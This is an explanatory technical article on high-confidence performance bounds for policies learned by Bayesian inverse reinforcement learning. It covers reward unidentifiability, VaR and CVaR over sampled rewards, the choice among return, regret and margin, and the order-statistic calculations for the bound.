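# Bounding and optimising a policy's performance with sampled reward functions

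## Uncertain rewards and the measures of risk used for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Designers can write this rule down for a board game, but they mostly cannot for driving or hospital care. For example, nobody knows how many seconds of delay are worth one uncomfortable lane change. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an expert performs the task and an algorithm infers the reward function that the expert seems to be maximising. Related methods infer the reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

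The agent never observes the reward function it is meant to optimise. Bayesian methods represent this uncertainty with hundreds or thousands of sampled reward functions, in which those that fit the evidence better appear more often. An engineer can score any behaviour under every sample and check how low the worst scores are. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that learns to lift patients from their beds by watching people do it. Its owners would not want to put it to work without a high-confidence upper bound on how far its performance may fall short of the best possible. If the bound were too high, the robot could request more demonstrations.

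### Policies, returns and feature counts

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving from state s to state s′ after each action a, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return under R is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

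ρ(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

The expectation is over the starting state, the random moves of the environment and any randomness in the policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted by about 0.35. Solving the MDP, or planning, means finding the policy with the highest return for a given R. It also gives the optimal Q-value Q∗(s, a), which is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

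Much of the literature, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) included, also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). The driving simulator of Brown and Niekum has six such features, five for the lane the car is in (two of them off-road) and one for a collision. The feature counts μ(π) are the expected discounted totals of each feature under a policy, here roughly how long the car spends in each lane and in collision. The return is then simply

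ρ(π, R) = w · μ(π)

so that once the feature counts are known, scoring the policy under another candidate reward takes six multiplications.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) argues that assuming the reward is linear in features loses very little generality, because the features may be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state, and a separate feature for every state–action pair allows every possible reward. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) calls the same class of rewards very restrictive, because it presupposes carefully hand-crafted features. Both are right, because a feature for every state removes the restriction but also makes evidence about the states an expert visited of little use for inferring rewards in the states the expert did not visit. The purpose of using features was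 to generalise across states.

### Why demonstrations never single out one reward function

Some of the ambiguity is trivial because it doesn't affect what an optimal agent does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to the reward of every state only gives the agent the same extra reward wherever it goes, and that multiplying all rewards by a positive number only changes the units.

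Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy starting from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. A count by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, shows how much room this leaves. With n states and k actions, a reward function on state–action pairs consists of nk numbers. The expert's policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining n numbers are free: one can choose the long-run value of every state at will, and exactly one reward function will both produce those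 values and explain the observed policy. (Their result is for experts whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, so that every action has some probability.)

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which ambiguities in the reward remain even with infinitely many demonstrations. Demonstrations from an optimal expert reveal which actions are best in the states the expert visits, but not by how much, so any change to the reward that keeps those actions best is undetectable. An expert who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a known formula, is more informative, because the frequency of each mistake reflects how much reward it loses. Three kinds of change to the reward are still undetectable in that case: potential shaping, redistributing reward among an action's possible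 outcomes without changing their average, and changing the reward of unreachable transitions.

Skalse and colleagues add that most of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, because all the remaining reward functions lead to one. This holds only if data is unlimited and the environment stays the same. If the transition probabilities change and rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the probabilities have changed.

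In practice, the shortage of data matters most. Brown and colleagues built a small grid with white cells, red cells and an exit, and gave the agent one demonstration, in which the expert walks to the exit over white cells only. The agent can infer that red is worse than white, but not how much worse. From the top right corner, which the expert never visited, the shortest way out leads through red. The demonstration fits both a mild penalty for red, which would make this shortcut sensible, and a strong one, which would make it disastrous.

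### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Instead of choosing one of the fitting rewards by some tie-breaking rule, one can keep them all and weight them. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this in 2007. Their illustration is an MDP with four states in which the expert's preferred action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any of the three would explain the choice. By Bayes' theorem, the reward posterior after demonstrations D is

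P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

where the prior P(R) expresses what was plausible beforehand, and the likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that an expert with reward R would have behaved as observed.

The likelihood needs a model of the expert. The standard one is the softmax, or Boltzmann, model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q∗(s, b))

with the sum running over all actions b available in s. Given R, the model treats the expert's choices as independent, so the likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations is the product of these terms. It does not matter if the demonstrations are incomplete or come from scattered moments, since each state–action pair contributes a factor of its own.

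The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. (Brown and Niekum write it as c; other papers use α, which here stands for the risk level.) At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert approaches perfection. Suppose there are two actions, and one is better by 0.1 under some candidate reward. The model then gives the better action a probability of 52% if β = 1, 73% if β = 10 and 99.995% if β = 100. One demonstration of the worse action is therefore hardly any evidence against that candidate at β = 1, but almost rules it out at β = 100. Because β multiplies the Q-values, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the likelihood unchanged, so researchers usually fix the scale of the reward. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, and Brown and colleagues require the squares to sum to 1. Values of β range from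 2 in some recent gridworld tests to 500 in older work with expert demonstrations, and a badly chosen value can spoil a bound, as later sections show.

The same scheme works for preferences between behaviours if only the likelihood is changed. If G(ζ) is the discounted reward along a stretch of behaviour ζ, the probability that a person prefers ζ₂ to ζ₁ is exp(βG(ζ₂)) / (exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))).

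Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior within fixed limits for someone with no information, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior where most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few valuable goal states. The choice matters most where the demonstrations give no information about the reward. If nothing the expert did depends on the penalty for red cells, the posterior for that penalty is just the prior.

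The posterior has a closed form only in a few special cases, so researchers sample from it, most often by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). From its current reward function R, the algorithm proposes a nearby R̃, computes prior times likelihood for both, and moves to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃ | D)/P(R | D)}; otherwise it stays at R. The unknown normalising constant of the posterior cancels in this ratio. In the long run the algorithm visits each region of reward space in proportion to its posterior probability, and the reward functions it visits serve as the samples. Neighbouring samples resemble each other and early ones reflect the arbitrary starting point, so Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves about 495 samples.

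Most of the computation goes into the likelihood, which contains Q∗, so each of the 10,000 proposals requires solving a new MDP. Ramachandran and Amir reduce this work with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which keeps the current optimal policy from one step to the next. A small change in the rewards usually leaves that policy optimal or nearly so, and a few updates are then enough to correct it. They also proved that, with a uniform prior, the walk converges in a number of steps that grows roughly as the square of the number of states, provided the largest permitted reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. They regard this condition as harmless because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards, but if β is held fixed, shrinking the rewards amounts to assuming a noisier expert.

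Another remedy is to compute rewards from Q-values, which avoids the planning needed to compute Q-values from rewards. It requires only a simple formula: R(s, a) equals Q∗(s, a) minus γ times the expected best Q-value in the next state. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) run the random walk over Q-values and compute the matching rewards at each step. Their method, ValueWalk, still samples from the true posterior in finite problems. It does not scale to large problems, where researchers use approximations of the posterior whose errors need separate treatment.

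### Reward uncertainty and chance

A policy's outcome can be uncertain because the environment is random or because the reward function is unknown. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. The gridworlds of Brown and Niekum have aleatoric uncertainty because a move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. More demonstrations reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

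These methods address uncertainty about the reward. For each reward sample, the return is a single number averaged over individual runs, so the spread in returns comes only from differences between reward functions. A bound on this spread does not cover variation between runs under the same reward. For example, a plan that earns 6 on every run and a plan that earns 100 on half of its runs and −88 on the other half both have a return of 6, so no calculation from returns can distinguish them. Other work on imitation learning addresses risk from random transitions, but Brown and colleagues note that it typically assumes a cautious expert and tries to match the expert's degree of caution. A policy that is robust to reward uncertainty may be more cautious than the person it learned from.

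### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) come from finance, where the quantity of interest is usually a loss and high values are bad. For a loss Z and a risk level α such as 0.95, VaR is the smallest number z such that Z is at most z with probability at least α. Brown and Niekum use this form, because the quantity they bound is regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward function. For a return X, where low values are bad, the definition is the mirror image:

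VaR(X) = the largest x such that P(X ≥ x) ≥ α

If the loss is the negative of the return, the two definitions give the same number with opposite signs. From here on, α is near 1, and VaR and CVaR describe the worst 1 − α share of reward samples, meaning those with the lowest returns or the highest regret or other loss. Some papers label the same level by the size of the tail and write 0.05 or 0.1.

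VaR marks the edge of the bad tail and does not depend on anything beyond it. CVaR is the average over the tail. Textbooks often define it as the expected value of X given that X is no better than VaR, which is correct for smooth distributions but can go badly wrong for a finite set of samples, where many may sit exactly at the edge. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that works for any distribution:

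CVaR(X) = max over σ of { σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) }

where (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls short of σ, or zero if it does not. The effect is to average over exactly the worst 1 − α share of the probability. If the edge of that share cuts through a sample, the sample counts in part, and so, as Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, put it for losses, CVaR is in general a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. CVaR is also what risk theorists call coherent, meaning that it meets a short list of consistency conditions, one of which is that pooling two risks never makes them worse than the two taken separately. VaR can violate that condition.

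An invented example illustrates the measures, and later sections return to it. A robot has 20 equally likely reward samples and must choose between two plans, a shortcut over unfamiliar ground and a detour. The shortcut is good under most samples but terrible under sample 1. The detour is decent under every sample except sample 5, which penalises the ground the detour crosses.

| Plan | Sample 1 | Samples 2–4 | Sample 5 | Samples 6–20 | Mean | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
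|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −30 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 4 | −30 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | −10 | 6 | 5.2 | 6 | −10 |

The mean return is (−30 + 3 × 4 + 16 × 10)/20 = 7.1 for the shortcut and (−10 + 19 × 6)/20 = 5.2 for the detour. The shortcut's VaR is 4, because 19 of its 20 samples, exactly 95%, give at least 4 and only 16 give more. The detour's VaR is 6, because 19 of its samples give 6. The worst 5% of 20 samples is a single sample, so CVaR is the worst return, −30 for the shortcut and −10 for the detour. The general formula gives the same result. With α = 0.95 and 20 samples, it reduces to the maximum over σ of σ minus the sum of all shortfalls below σ. For the shortcut, this difference is −30 for every σ between −30 and 4, and lower for any other σ. The textbook definition would have averaged all samples at or below VaR, giving −4.5 for the shortcut and 5.2 for the detour.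 The detour's figure equals its mean because none of its returns exceeds 6.

The shortcut is better by 1.9 on average, but VaR and CVaR both favour the detour. A risk-neutral learner considers only the average, so it would prefer the shortcut. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the best average return over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. This holds because return is linear in the reward. A risk-neutral learner can therefore average the 20 samples into one reward function, plan for that and discard the samples. Optimising CVaR requires all the samples, because the policy determines which ones make up the bad tail. In this example, they are sample 1 for the shortcut and sample 5 for the detour.

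VaR and CVaR can also differ. If the shortcut earned −3,000 under sample 1, its VaR would still be 4, but its CVaR would be −3,000. With the shortcut's original returns, lowering the risk level to 0.8 puts the worst four samples in the tail and raises the shortcut's VaR to 10, above the detour's 6, but its CVaR of −4.5 remains well below the detour's 2. CVaR favours the shortcut only when the tail includes more than about half of the samples. The choice between the mean and CVaR depends on how much a bad outcome matters to the people affected, so calculation cannot settle it. Brown and colleagues therefore optimise a weighted blend of the two.

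The conflict can be much milder with a real posterior. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) used 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds with five short demonstrations each, and scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. Using ValueWalk's samples, they built one policy to maximise the mean return over the posterior and another to maximise the CVaR at 0.9, which is the mean over the worst tenth. The first policy had a mean of 112.1 and a CVaR of 59.9, and the second had a mean of 107.7 and a CVaR of 62.1. The 2.2-point gain in CVaR is small, given standard errors of two to three points. The policy that was optimal for the true reward had a mean of only 64.0 and a CVaR of −4.1, because it did not avoid states that the demonstrations had left uncertain.

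## Choosing which performance figure to bound

VaR and CVaR are calculated from one number for each reward sample. That number was return in the two-plan example and is regret in Brown and Niekum's bound. It can also be performance relative to a demonstrator or to a policy already in use. The choice affects how much computation a bound takes and can change which of two policies appears safer.

### Return and regret

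A lower bound on the return ρ(π, R) is a minimum for what the policy will earn on average, regardless of whether another policy could earn more. Return also takes the least computation of the performance figures. With rewards that are linear in k features, an engineer estimates the feature counts μ(π) once and stacks the N sampled weight vectors into a matrix W. The product Wμ(π) then contains the return under every sample. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) calculate how much computation this saves in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Evaluating a policy exactly in a problem with |S| states takes on the order of |S|³ operations, so N separate evaluations take N|S|³. Sharing the feature counts reduces this to |S|³ + Nk. For a 9 × 9 grid with 8 features and 495 samples, that is about 535,000 operations instead of 263 million.

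Regret compares the policy with the best one available under the same reward function:

regret(π, R) = max over π′ of ρ(π′, R) − ρ(π, R)

A policy can have a low return because it is bad or because no policy can achieve a high return under the reward function. Regret distinguishes these cases because it is zero when no other policy could do better. An upper bound on regret is therefore useful for deciding whether to collect more demonstrations. If the goal is to guarantee a minimum return, a lower bound on return is more suitable.

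Computing regret requires the optimal policy for every sampled reward function. This takes little extra computation in small problems where Bayesian IRL produced the samples, because the sampler has already computed Q∗ for each of them. It is impractical when the samples come from a method that avoids planning. Brown, Coleman and colleagues drew 100,000 reward samples for Atari video games from preferences in about five minutes on a laptop. Training an agent for just one reward function took more than ten hours on a graphics processor. Computing regret for all the samples would have taken over a million hours, so they bounded return instead.

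Suppose the robot in the two-plan example has no third option. The best return under each sample is then the higher of the two plans' returns, and the regrets are as follows.

| | Sample 1 | Samples 2–4 | Sample 5 | Samples 6–20 | Mean | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best return | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | | | |
| Regret of shortcut | 36 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2 | 36 |
| Regret of detour | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 20 |

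The detour has the better VaR of return, 6 against 4, but the shortcut has the better VaR of regret, 2 against 4 (lower is better for regret). In both calculations, VaR leaves out each plan's single worst sample. The shortcut's return of 4 comes from samples 2–4, where the detour would have earned 6, so the shortcut's regret there is only 2. The detour earns a steady 6, but under samples 6–20 the shortcut would have earned 10, so the detour's regret there is 4.

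The mean always ranks the plans the same way on regret as on return. The best return under a given sample is the same whichever plan is being scored, so the plans differ by 1.9 in mean regret, just as they do in mean return. The detour has the better CVaR on both return and regret here, but in other examples the plan with the better CVaR on return can have the worse CVaR on regret.

Regret can also be used without assigning probabilities to the reward functions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) recommends the policy whose largest regret over all feasible reward functions is smallest. It describes the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the reward function after seeing the policy. This criterion selects the detour, because its largest regret is 20 and the shortcut's is 36.

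### Why rewards need a fixed scale

Rescaling a reward function changes no decisions, but it does rescale return and regret. Brown and Niekum point out that a bound on regret is therefore meaningless without a fixed scale, since rescaling can move the regret of any suboptimal policy anywhere between zero and infinity. To fix the scale, they require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

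The fixed scale is still a convention. If a weight vector is spread evenly over 64 features, each weight is 1/64 when the absolute values must sum to 1, and 1/8 when the squares must sum to 1. Every regret under that vector is eight times as large with the second rule, so bounds computed under different rules are not comparable. The rule can also change which plan wins. If it had shrunk the rewards in samples 6–20 to a quarter of their size, the detour's regret in those samples would be 1 instead of 4, and its VaR would fall to 1. The detour would then win on regret as well, although the better plan under each sample would be the same.

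A fixed scale also doesn't make the units meaningful. Brown, Coleman and colleagues bounded the return of four partly trained policies for the Atari game Beam Rider. The best policy had a lower bound of 31.5 and an average game score of 2,586.7, and the worst had 7.9 and 480.6. Someone told only that the bound is 31.5 cannot tell whether the policy plays well. Multiplying the bound by a constant doesn't recover the game score either, because the ratio of score to bound is 82 for the best policy and 61 for the worst.

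Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a threshold in raw reward units "uninterpretable" for this reason. They divide regret by the gap between the best policy and a policy π_rand that chooses every action with equal probability:

normalised regret(π, R) = [ρ(π∗, R) − ρ(π, R)] / [ρ(π∗, R) − ρ(π_rand, R)]

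where π∗ is the optimal policy for R. An optimal policy scores 0, a policy no better than random scores 1, and a policy worse than random scores more than 1. A bound of 0.3 means that the policy gives up at most 30% of what separates the best policy from random behaviour. Rescaling the reward multiplies numerator and denominator alike. A constant added to every return, which is also all that potential shaping amounts to, cancels in both differences. The cost is that of regret plus an evaluation of the random policy, which with linear rewards takes one more set of feature counts.

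The division also removes information about how much is at stake. If random behaviour in the two-plan example means tossing a coin between the plans, choosing the wrong plan always gives a normalised regret of 2, whether it loses 2 points or 36. VaR at 0.95 is then 2 for both plans, although the shortcut is wrong under 4 samples and the detour under 16. In larger problems, a sample under which random behaviour is nearly optimal has a denominator close to zero, so a trivial loss can give an enormous normalised regret.

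### Comparison with a demonstrator or a baseline

The margin over a demonstrator with policy π_E is

margin(π, R) = ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R) = w · (μ(π) − μ(π_E))

A lower bound on the margin, the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, limits how much worse than the demonstrator the robot may be. Computing the margin doesn't require an optimal policy, so it takes hardly more computation than the return. The demonstrator's feature counts are the average discounted feature totals in the recorded trajectories. However, a good margin over a poor demonstrator isn't evidence of a good policy.

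Brown and colleagues showed that optimising for return and optimising for margin can produce different behaviour. They used the grid of white and red cells described earlier, which has a shortcut through red. With 2,000 reward samples and α = 0.95, they computed the policy with the best CVaR for each figure. The policy optimised for return crosses one red cell, because some samples penalise white cells too and red cells only slightly more, which makes a long route over white risky. The policy optimised for margin avoids red, because a large penalty for white lowers both the robot's return and the demonstrator's, whereas a large penalty for red lowers only the robot's.

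Margin therefore makes the demonstrator's habits the standard of safety. In the two-plan example, whichever plan the demonstrator took has the higher VaR of the margin. If the demonstrator took the detour, the VaR is −2 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour. If the demonstrator took the shortcut, it is 0 for the shortcut and −4 for the detour.

For a robot that arrives with a safe but mediocre default policy π_base, Trinh and colleagues suggest the percentage improvement over that baseline:

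improvement(π, R) = [ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_base, R)] / ρ(π_base, R)

A percentage improvement, such as "at least 20% better than the default", is easy to understand, and calculating it again requires no planning. But the formula works only if the baseline's return is positive and well away from zero. With the detour as the baseline, the shortcut earns 10 against 6 under samples 6–20, an improvement of 67%. Under sample 5 it earns 10 against −10, and the formula gives −200% for a gain of 20 points. Negative returns are normal in tasks that penalise every step. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline's return would correct the sign, but the percentage would still change if a constant were added to both returns. Adding 100 to both returns under samples 6–20, for example, would reduce the improvement from 67% to less than 4%.

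### The worst-case feature-count bound

It is possible to bound regret without a reward posterior. If the demonstrator is optimal, the regret of an evaluation policy π is w · (μ(π_E) − μ(π)), and only w is unknown. When the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, the worst choice puts all the weight on the feature with the largest gap:

max over w of w · (μ(π_E) − μ(π)) = max over i of |μᵢ(π_E) − μᵢ(π)|

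Suppose the gaps in three features are 0.5, −2 and 1. The worst reward function has weight −1 on the second feature, and the bound is 2. Abbeel and Ng had used the Euclidean length of the gap vector, here 2.29, which is never smaller than the largest single gap.

The same formula shows how large regret can get. With features between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, every feature count lies between 0 and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so no gap, and therefore no regret, can exceed 10.

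In Brown and Niekum's tests on 200 random gridworlds with optimal demonstrations, the feature-count bound always held, but bounds from reward samples were often four times tighter. The feature-count bound can be loose because it covers the worst-case reward function, which the demonstrations may make very unlikely. It also requires complete trajectories, and enough of them to estimate the demonstrator's feature counts. If the demonstrator is not optimal, the bound limits only how far the policy falls short of the demonstrator.

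*Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives a small example of what the bound misses. A robot receives three demonstrations, one after another, in a grid with several starting cells. After two demonstrations, all the bounds from reward samples were below 0.0074, because the third adds no information about the reward. The feature-count bound fell only after the third, when the robot had a demonstration from every starting cell.

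### Bounds that count demonstrations

With few demonstrations, the estimated feature counts may be far from the true ones. Abbeel and Ng controlled this error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m independent, bounded observations is likely to stray from its expected value. A discounted feature total multiplied by 1 − γ lies between 0 and 1, so for each feature the estimate μ̂ᵢ satisfies

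P( (1 − γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m)

The probability that any of the k features is off by this much is at most k times as large. Setting τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k) keeps the Euclidean error of the whole vector within ε/2. Their algorithm then finds a policy whose feature counts match the estimate to within another ε/2, which puts its return within ε of the demonstrator's. The number of demonstrations that suffices, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

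m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here δ is the probability of drawing an unrepresentative set of demonstrations. It has nothing to do with sampling reward functions.

This guarantee keeps the learner's performance close to the demonstrator's, so the learner can't do much better or much worse. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removes the upper limit. The learner chooses a policy to maximise its margin over the demonstrator, while an adversary chooses the weights to minimise that margin. If the designer knows in advance which features are good and which are bad, the learner can beat the demonstrator. With exact planning and exact features, the paper's requirement replaces the factor 2k with 18, which is an improvement only for tasks with more than nine features.

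Brown and Niekum turned this requirement around to get a bound on regret for a given number of demonstrations:

ε = 3/(1 − γ) × √( (2/m) log(2k/δ) )

They compared it with their sampled bound on 200 random gridworlds with eight features and γ = 0.9, using a policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. All bounds had 95% confidence.

| Bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Tasks where it held |
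|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, VaR at 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Sampled, VaR at 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

By their calculation, the Hoeffding-type bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that the sampled bound reaches with one. Since regret in these gridworlds cannot exceed 10, even the value after nine demonstrations carries no information. (With k = 8 and δ = 0.05, the formula as printed gives about 102 for one demonstration and a requirement of about 11,800, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

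Much of the looseness comes from the constants in the algorithm's analysis. Hoeffding's inequality on its own shows that any policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most the largest gap between the policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's estimated feature counts, plus √(log(2k/δ)/(2m))/(1 − γ). In the same gridworlds, the second term falls to 0.94 after about 330 demonstrations. That is far fewer than 23,146, but still too many for a person teaching a robot by hand.

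Trinh and colleagues calculated the requirements for gridworlds in which a robot should reach a given regret with 95% confidence.

| Demonstrations needed for a regret of | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire | 146,000 | 228,000 | 406,000 | 914,000 | 3.65 million |
| Abbeel and Ng | 65,000 | 102,000 | 180,000 | 406,000 | 1.62 million |

The thresholds are labelled as normalised regret, but the numbers match the formulas for four features and γ = 0.95 with each threshold entered as a raw ε. This overstates the number of demonstrations required wherever the best policy beats random behaviour by more than one unit. If the gap is 5 units, for example, a normalised regret of 0.1 is a raw regret of 0.5, so the column for 0.5 applies. Even that column requires tens of thousands of demonstrations, which is still out of reach.

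The advantage of the Hoeffding-type guarantees is that they hold for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. They need no prior and no value of β, and the demonstrator need not be optimal, because the comparison is with the demonstrator's own return. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation. A posterior bound at 0.95 leaves out 5% of the reward posterior, which may contain the true reward function. It also depends on the prior and on the model of the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum obtained their 98% success rate in gridworlds with optimal demonstrations, for which they had chosen a suitably high β of 100.

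## Computing a bound from sampled rewards

Once the reward samples exist, turning them into a bound takes little more than sorting. The algorithm of Brown and Niekum needs the task without its reward function, the demonstrations, an evaluation policy π, a rationality parameter β, a risk level α and a sampling confidence 1 − δ, which they set to 95%. It has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the reward posterior with MCMC.
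2. For each of them, compute the evaluation policy's regret, Zᵢ = regret(π, Rᵢ).
3. Sort the regrets from lowest to highest, so that Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_N.
4. Return Y_k, the k-th lowest regret, for a position k that depends only on N, α and δ.

The evaluation policy can come from any source, including hand-tuning or training on a different task. The second step can use any other performance measure instead of regret. To get a lower bound on return, the engineer takes the k-th highest return.

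### Choosing the position k

With Brown and Niekum's 495 samples and α = 0.95, the natural estimate of VaR is the 471st smallest regret, the first with at least 95% of the samples at or below it. But about half of all sets of 495 samples would give an estimate below the posterior's true VaR. Using a regret further up the sorted list makes an underestimate less likely, and the binomial distribution gives the number of places to move up.

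Let ν be the true VaR of the regret under the posterior. If regret varies smoothly, each independent sample lies below ν with probability α. The j-th lowest regret is at or above ν exactly when at most j − 1 of the N samples lie below ν, which gives

P(Y_j ≥ ν) = Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, j − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i samples out of N. The position k is the smallest j for which this sum reaches 1 − δ. The rule goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941, and *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives it in this form.

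Many samples may give exactly the same regret. For example, the evaluation policy has zero regret under every sample for which it is optimal. The bound still holds with such ties, because they can only reduce the share of samples strictly below ν, so the confidence is at least as high as the formula gives.

Brown and Niekum replace the binomial sum with a normal approximation. The number of samples below ν has mean Nα and standard deviation √(Nα(1 − α)), and their position is

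k = Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

with z = 1.645 for 95% confidence. For N = 495 and α = 0.95 the formula gives 470.25 + 1.645 × 4.85 − 0.5 = 477.7, so k = 478. For α = 0.99 it gives 490.05 + 1.645 × 2.21 − 0.5 = 493.2, so k = 494.

The value 478 is one too low because Brown and Niekum's printed sum runs from 1 to j instead of from 0 to j − 1. It therefore counts the case in which exactly j samples lie below ν, although Y_j is then below ν as well. With the correct sum, the normal approximation ends in + ½. By the exact binomial sum, the 478th regret has a confidence of 93.8% and the 479th has 96.1%, so k should be 479. For α = 0.99, the exact sum also gives 494, with a confidence of 95.9%, because the error in the normal approximation cancels the indexing error.

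Trinh and colleagues derive the sum with the correct limits but then set k to the inverse of the binomial distribution function at 0.95. That inverse is the smallest m for which the chance of m or fewer samples below ν is at least 95%, so it gives j − 1 rather than j. For 495 samples, it is 478 at α = 0.95 and 493 at α = 0.99. If the sorted list is numbered from 1, both values are one too low, and at α = 0.99 the 493rd regret has a confidence of only 87.2%. If the numbering starts at 0, as in Python, item 493 is the 494th value and the result is correct. The paper's appendix returns to the formula with − ½. An engineer who reuses either method should check where the numbering starts and evaluate the binomial sum directly, which takes one line of code.

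### The minimum number of samples

The highest position available is N, which corresponds to the largest regret in the sample. That regret falls below ν only if all N samples do, which happens with probability α^N. A bound with 95% sampling confidence therefore requires α^N ≤ 0.05. For α = 0.95 this means at least 59 independent samples, and for α = 0.99 at least 299. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same two sample sizes for engineers who have to bound contamination from a few measurements.

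The 20 reward samples in the two-plan example would be too few if they were drawn from a larger posterior. The shortcut's largest regret, 36, would then bound the posterior's VaR at 0.95 with only 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% confidence. Sample sets in current research can be small too. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collected 200 MCMC samples per round and generally kept 50. That may be plenty for choosing which demonstration to request next, as the paper did, but the largest of 50 regrets bounds the VaR at 0.95 with only 92.3% confidence.

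A bound from exactly 59 samples is valid but can vary a lot between sets of samples, because it depends on a single extreme value. In a simulation in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), the largest value in the first set of 59 was about 45, and 234 of 1,000 more such sets had a larger maximum. With more samples, k moves away from the end of the list and the bound depends less on chance. The bound also becomes tighter, because the margin between k/N and α shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

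### Correlated samples

The binomial formula assumes independent samples, but MCMC samples are correlated. Brown and Niekum's chain changes pairs of weights by only 0.01 per step, so keeping every 20th sample may not remove the correlation.

The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would contain as much information as the correlated ones. The bound depends on how many samples lie below ν, so the relevant correlation is between the yes-or-no values that record whether each sample lies below ν. If this correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring samples, 0.8² between samples two places apart, and so on, the effective sample size is N × (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8). For 495 samples, this is 55, which is too few for any bound at α = 0.95 with 95% confidence.

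Milder correlation also lowers the confidence. If 495 samples are only as informative as 100 independent ones, the confidence of the 479th regret drops from 96% to roughly 80%. Keeping only 100 well-separated samples and returning the 99th regret restores it to 96%. The 395 discarded samples contained little extra information about the tail, and without them the binomial formula applies again.

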